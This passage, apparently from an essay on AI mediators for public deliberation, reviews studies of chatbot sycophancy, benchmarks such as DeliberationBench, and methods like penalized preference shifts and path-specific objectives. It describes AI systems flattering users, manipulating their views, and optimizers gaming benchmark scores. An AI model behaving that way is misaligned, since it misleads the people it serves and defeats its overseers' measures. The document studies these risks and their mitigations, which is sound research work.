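Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, since a chatbot may contradict people less than a political opponent would. They did not test this. The polls also lasted much longer and included balanced briefings, expert panels and discussions with strangers. Any of these could have brought people closer together.

An invented example shows how the average and the spread can come apart. Four people rate a ban on cages from 0 to 10:

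| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 5, 5, 7 | 5 | 1.4 |
| After a deliberative poll | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.7 |
| After talking to an AI | 3, 6, 6, 9 | 6 | 2.1 |

An organiser who compared only the averages would conclude that the AI had the same effect as the poll. Correlating the shifts leaves out even more. If three proposals moved by −1, 0 and +1 points in a poll, and by +1, +2 and +3 after AI conversations, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the AI had increased support for all three, including the one that lost support in the poll. Organisers therefore need to compare the direction, size and spread of the shifts, and the views of subgroups, before they treat a resemblance to a poll as reassuring.

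Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models on the benchmark, because people may reach the same view through very different processes, and an AI might sometimes influence them better than a poll would, in which case penalizing the difference would be a mistake. In a later article, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They also have to assume that another random sample of citizens would have changed its mind in much the same way. They treat a near-zero or negative correlation as a warning, but don't consider a correlation of one ideal.

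This caution seems right, because an optimizer could raise the correlation without any deliberation. The polls' results are known, so it could learn which way opinion had moved on each of the 65 proposals and push people in that direction. Keeping the benchmark out of training may not be enough. Kroner Dale and colleagues hope developers will publish new models' results on it, and a company that compares several versions before publishing could pick one because it scores well. They also plan to test new models on simulated users first and run an experiment with people only if the simulation shows something unusual. If a model influences real people in ways the simulated users don't reproduce, the more reliable experiment would not be run.

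### Help before the discussion

An AI could also help people prepare and then leave them to deliberate with one another. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or police use of live facial recognition.

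Participants first read a neutral introduction and gave their view. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some watched an unrelated video. Others wrote answers to questions about what they thought, what they knew or only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The rest discussed the same topics with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and help people examine their own reasoning. Each group then held a text discussion without the chatbot.

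Discussions after the chatbot conversations scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the Discourse Quality Index than discussions after the video, and 0.27 higher than discussions after writing alone. The first difference means about 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members had disagreed at the start. Writing alone did not measurably improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

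Li and colleagues could also check for steering by comparing the chatbot with the other two conditions. By the end, people's positions had moved by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video, with no difference in direction. The chatbot mainly affected when people changed their minds. During the seven minutes, 30 percent of its users changed their rating, compared with 17 percent of the people watching the video. The video group then changed more during the discussion.

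In all three conditions, the most extreme members of a group moved closer together during the discussion. This contrasts with the wider spread in DeliberationBench, where people talked only to a chatbot. The topics and measures differ, but talking to one another may be what brings people's views together.

This design gives the AI less opportunity to shape the result, because it can't respond during the group discussion and other people can challenge whatever it left out. But it still talks to every member in private beforehand. A version that developers had selected for high discourse scores could use those seven minutes to give members polished contributions to repeat in the group. Li and colleagues prompted an existing model rather than training it on the index, so their results don't show how a model optimized for the index would behave.

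### Separate measurers

In this experiment, the same model, gemma-4-31b-it, was both the chatbot and the judge that scored the discussions. People who had just talked to it may have picked up phrases it tends to score highly. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's, had people check 108 messages, and reported good agreement. This makes a large error unlikely, although both models come from Google, where most of the researchers work.

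Organisers can go further by having a separate body choose the questions, interview participants and keep the data. The mediator then can't choose an easy rebuttal or word a retest in its own favour. The separate body needs its own funding and the right to publish results the mediator's developer dislikes, but it doesn't need a theory of how AI influences people.

Courts divide roles in a similar way when judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. On a panel, separating the roles fails, as any hidden measure does, if the developer adjusts the mediator after seeing each score. It also can't stop the mediator from changing the people who take the test.

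### Penalizing shifts in preferences

Another approach is to make influence costly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, start from the problem that a recommender earns more if it makes its users easier to please. They first train a model on records of past users to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then choose some "safe" preferences for comparison, and reward the recommender for content that users would also like if they held those preferences:

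reward = engagement by current preferences + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by natural preferences

Natural preferences are those a user would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who could develop different preferences, some easier to exploit than others. Both systems in the table learned to maximize long-term reward.

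| Preferences used to judge engagement | Ordinary recommender | Penalized recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary recommender scored well only when judged by the preferences it had helped create. The penalized one got somewhat less current engagement but scored far better by the other two standards. Much of that improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers trained it on the sum in the last row. More encouragingly, it did almost as well (15.52) when the researchers trained it on predicted users and tested it on the simulated ones.

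A panel's organisers would need data on how people's views develop under several different mediators, and a rule linking those views to the answers people give. They would also have to decide which changes are safe, and the method is most likely to fail at this step.

Suppose a panel member would rate one draft 9 out of 10 by the views she ends up with, 2 by those she arrived with, and 3 by those she would have formed from random reading. She would rate another draft 6 by all three standards. The penalized scores are 14 and 18, so the mediator prefers the second draft. The formula gives this result whether the mediator flattered her into giving the 9, in which case the result is good, or she gave it because she had learned how hens behave in cages, in which case it is bad.

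In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that using natural preferences as the standard means giving up on AI that helps people improve their views more than they would have anyway. They also consider forbidding any departure from the natural course, but in most of their examples, the AI's best option under that rule is to do nothing.

### Ignoring effects through preferences

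A mediator could also change people's views without being rewarded for it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to specify what they want there and deliberate action could easily do harm. One of its examples is a person's political beliefs. The paper's method rewards an AI only for the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

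They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It adapts to changes in the delicate state but has no incentive to cause them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes a related idea, deliberately giving an AI an incorrect causal model so that it has no incentive to manipulate people.

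For a mediator rewarded for endorsement, the change would be as follows:

ordinary reward = how well the draft suits people's views after the mediator has influenced them

path-specific reward = how well the draft suits the views they would have had without that influence

The mediator could still earn points by finding a better wording, but not by changing anyone's mind. The same method isn't suitable for rewarding retest stability or rebuttal resistance, because those markers measure only people's views, and a reward that ignores every effect on views will be the same whatever the mediator does. The method removes the incentive to teach people about egg prices as well as the incentive to make them stubborn, since both involve changing how people think. Organisers could therefore use the method to train a mediator on endorsement and keep the four markers for checking the results.

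The designers need a causal diagram that separates the delicate part from the rest, and an estimate of how people's views would have developed without the mediator. Experiments generally can't determine these effects beyond a single step, so they also need a simulation or further assumptions. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate, which is a moral decision.

Removing an AI's incentive to change people's views doesn't prevent it from changing them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. They therefore consider the method safe only where views are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, and they say this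 is hard to prove. A mediator that accurately summarised people's views and read them back might entrench those views without being rewarded for it.

### Selection by customers

A sceptic could reply that the reward formula hardly matters, because the market rewards agreement anyway. Suppose two chatbots, one candid and one validating, start with the same number of users, and each month 2 percent of the candid one's users switch to the other. After two years, the validating chatbot would have 69 percent of the users, even if neither company had trained its model to please people.

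There is evidence that people's reactions push in this direction. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants thought a sycophantic model was more capable and more moral, and the researchers warn that such preferences could encourage sycophancy. Enríquez and colleagues note that people may prefer being validated to being challenged, so satisfying users can conflict with good deliberation. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) points to updates that OpenAI withdrew because they made its models too flattering. OpenAI did release those updates, but the withdrawals also show that commercial pressure can work against flattery once the flattery becomes obvious.

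DeliberationBench offers some evidence against the objection. Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most questions. Yet the six models' effects on opinion did not differ significantly overall. Choosing the most popular of the six might therefore have made little difference to what people came to believe. But all six were commercial or widely used models that may have faced similar pressures, so comparing them can't show how those pressures had already affected the models.

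The objection does show that organisers can't rely on a developer's promise not to train for agreement. They should choose a mediator by how accurately it represents people and what it leaves out, not by how much participants enjoyed using it. If they renew the contract of whichever mediator gets the best satisfaction ratings, they are selecting for agreement themselves.

### What refusing would cost

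Strict limits on optimization could also deprive many people of the chance to take part in deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues note that even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred participants and that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200. In a country with 50 million adults, an annual assembly of 200 would include only about one adult in 4,000 over 60 years. AI could help far more people take part, at a small extra cost per person.

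The Habermas Machine has already produced some of these benefits by optimizing for predicted endorsement. Tessler and colleagues think its main promise is to make deliberation quick, fair and possible on a large scale, more than to outperform people. Organisers who refused to optimize even for endorsement would probably get worse drafts, and those who can't afford human mediators might get no deliberation at all.

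On present evidence, developers give up much less by refusing to optimize for the agreement markers. Nobody has shown that training an AI on retest stability or rebuttal resistance improves anyone's thinking. The chatbot that Li and colleagues tested improved discussions without being trained on the Discourse Quality Index. But writing its instructions may have involved some weak optimization, so the experiment doesn't show that developers can do without it altogether.

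Enríquez and colleagues want AI to make information easier to reach, but not to shorten the work of understanding other people and reconsidering one's own view. By that standard, a developer could optimize translations, or how accurately a summary reports each person's objection, because the people concerned can check the result against what they said. The farmers can tell whether a summary mentions their loans, but they can less easily tell whether a mediator has made them more thoughtful or only more certain.
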